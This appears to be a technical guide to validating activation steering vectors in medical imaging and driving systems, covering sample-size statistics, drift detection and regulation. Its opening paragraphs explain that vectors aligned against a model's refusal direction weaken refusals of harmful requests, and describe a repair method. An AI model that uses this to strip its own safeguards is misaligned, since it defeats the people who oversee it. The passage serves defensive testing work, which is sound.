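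The cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on refusals much better than the name of the trait, which was an unreliable guide. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors pointing against this direction weakened refusals, and those pointing along it strengthened them. The cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. The effect also grew with model size among the Qwen models, so a safe result on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

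Calculating this cosine takes little effort and would make a useful early warning. It can't replace a test, however. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector undid only part of the damage. They instead used optimisation to learn which direction r, of length 1, to remove:

v′ = v − (r·v)r

The optimisation searches for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the steered model's output close to what the original vector produced and without making the model refuse more harmless requests. In three text models, the repaired vectors brought the average success rate of harmful requests close to or below the unsteered rate, and mostly kept their intended effect. This is encouraging, but the repaired vector v′ is a new vector, so a team that uses it has to repeat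 its other tests.

Li and Kasneci also report the worst combination of trait and attack alongside the average. In one model, the worst case under ordinary steering was about four times the average. Anyone who tests safety side effects should publish both figures, along with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. For a medical system, these should include requests that sound alarming, such as a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose.

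Both studies used text-only models. Steering a vision-language model plausibly has similar side effects, because the vector usually acts inside a language model that learned to refuse in the same way. Only a test on the model in question can confirm this, and it should include harmful requests written in the image as well as in the prompt.

### Work out how many cases are enough

Suppose that a system makes no serious errors in n test cases. If the cases are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

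(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures, 300 cases therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 cases support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Each failure raises the number of cases needed:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
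| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the bound no longer holds.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the system runs. A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would average one failure every two days. A driving model that processes ten frames a second would average one every 100 seconds, although not every wrong frame leads to a wrong action.

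A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that meet the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 0.007%, or one failure in 13,000 cases. A team that expects a rate closer to the limit should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

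The bound applies to the test's overall mix of cases, so it may not hold for rare conditions. If 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, 3,000 random X-rays include about 30 of them. Detecting all 30 shows only that the system misses fewer than about 10% of collapsed lungs. For a bound of 1%, the hospital would have to deliberately collect 300 such X-rays and report the results on them separately.

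#### Frames from the same drive are not independent

Neighbouring frames from one drive show the same street in the same light, so 3,000 frames contain much less information than 3,000 separate scenes. The usual correction divides the number of frames by a design effect:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same drive. If 3,000 frames come from 100 drives, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of frames is 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

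Recording more frames on the same drives hardly helps. Ten times as many frames would raise the effective number of independent frames only from 194 to 199, because with 100 drives and a correlation of 0.5 it can never exceed 100/0.5, or 200. To support the 0.1% figure with 30 frames per drive, the team would need 1,550 drives.

If a test has no failures, ρ can only be estimated from something else, such as the model's log-odds for the correct answer, which vary from frame to frame. But failures may be more or less closely correlated than the log-odds are. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each drive once, which gives a bound of 3% for 100 drives. Several X-rays of one patient, or several tiles of one satellite image, should likewise be counted once.

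#### A few hospitals say little about the rest

The formula also applies to hospitals. If a vector works at three hospitals picked at random from all those that might use it, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Ten successful hospitals lower the bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Testing at three hospitals can reveal an obvious problem, but it can't show that a vector will work almost everywhere, however many patients each hospital contributes. A cautious company would test at each new hospital before switching steering on there.

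Requiring every cell of the grid to pass can also lead to a good system being rejected. If a system has a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent cells, its chance of passing in all of them is only 12%. For a 90% chance overall, it needs a 99.5% chance in each cell, which means more images per cell or looser limits. It is better to allow for this when planning the test than to drop failing cells afterwards.

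### After release

However large the test, some images in use will be unlike anything in it. The system therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar images. One common approach measures how far the activation h for a new image lies from the average m of the approved images:

D² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

S is the covariance matrix of the approved images' activations, so a given distance counts for more in directions where those images vary little. With thousands of dimensions, the team would first have to compress the activations or collect a great many images. The team then sets a threshold, such as a value that 99% of approved images stay below.

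Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays a day, and ten of them fall outside the approved kind, perhaps because they show children or come from a new portable scanner. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary ones would flag nine of the ten, along with about five of the other 490. One unfamiliar image a day would still get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what steering does to such images, which is one more reason to include out-of-scope images in the grid. The team should also test the detector on kinds of image that weren't used to set its threshold, since the threshold may otherwise work only for the kinds of unfamiliar image the team thought of.

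Switching steering off when the detector flags an image is safe only if the unsteered model is good enough for the task on its own. If the hospital introduced steering because the model invented too many findings, removing the vector brings that problem back on the images that are hardest to interpret. Those X-rays should go to a radiologist without a draft report from the model. In a moving car there is no time to ask a person about a frame, so the fallback has to be automatic, such as relying on other sensors and slowing down, and the manufacturer has to test that fallback too.

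Detection works on one image at a time and can miss a gradual change. A hospital could also track the average length of the activations, the share of flagged images and how often steering changes the answer. These can be tracked without labels, but to measure accuracy, radiologists would have to read a random sample of images each month without seeing the drafts. If 300 independent images produce no serious errors, the upper bound on that month's serious error rate is again 1%. The FDA recommends monitoring for changes in input data, patients and users' behaviour, and warns that people may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated.

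The team has to test again after any change to the model, the vector or the rest of the frozen recipe. Even a new way of resizing images can alter the activations and therefore the vector's effect. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5, with a rank correlation of 0.769 in the original setting and 0.586 after they changed the prompt. Correlations of this size can help a team decide which vectors to try on a new model, but they are far too low to justify skipping the test. The team also needs to test each new version on some images that no earlier version has used, or it will gradually tune its system to the test.

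### What current rules require

Official rules and standards mostly cover whole products rather than methods of changing activations, so applying them to steering requires inference. That inference is often straightforward, because a vector that changes a device's output changes how the device performs.

In the United States, the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is not binding. The FDA has final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can submit an optional plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025), officials explained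 that a change has to follow the plan's methods and meet its performance criteria. Other changes may need a new submission.

A manufacturer could perhaps use such a plan to rebuild a steering vector for each new scanner, following a fixed procedure and keeping false and missed findings within fixed limits. The plan would probably not cover replacing a vector meant to reduce false findings with one meant to reduce missed findings, because that changes which errors the device is likely to make.

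The FDA has also begun to consider devices that generate text, and in August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than draft guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper says that nobody can test every possible input, and proposes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. This would suit steering, because a hospital could run the steered and unsteered models side by side on the same patients. The paper also notes that a device can change through its prompts and guardrails as well as its underlying model, and a steering vector is similar to both. The National Law Review's *FDA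 Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model. For steering, this would matter most when another company supplies that model and can update it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems should also withstand errors and faults, and be protected against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold, so a provider has to argue that its level is appropriate. For a steered system, separate figures for false and missed findings would support that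 argument better than a single score.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Article 15*, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that Annex III covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, while Annex I covers AI built into regulated products. A steered system for X-ray reports would probably fall under Annex I, as part of a medical device.

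The amended Act also narrows what counts as a safety component, a status that can make a system high-risk. According to the European Union's explanation, the provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, and functions that only assist the user do not qualify. The same steering vector would therefore be subject to fewer obligations in a system that describes the view to a passenger than in one that warns of pedestrians.

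For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to separate vehicle legislation, and manufacturers look to industry standards for methods. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards caused by inadequate design rather than broken parts, such as a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk from those they find. A steering vector that works in clear weather but makes the model miss pedestrians in fog would be a hazard of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, covering safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. Under either document, a manufacturer would have good reason to treat the vector, its strength and its gate as parts of the design, and to look for the weather, cameras and roads that make each of them fail.
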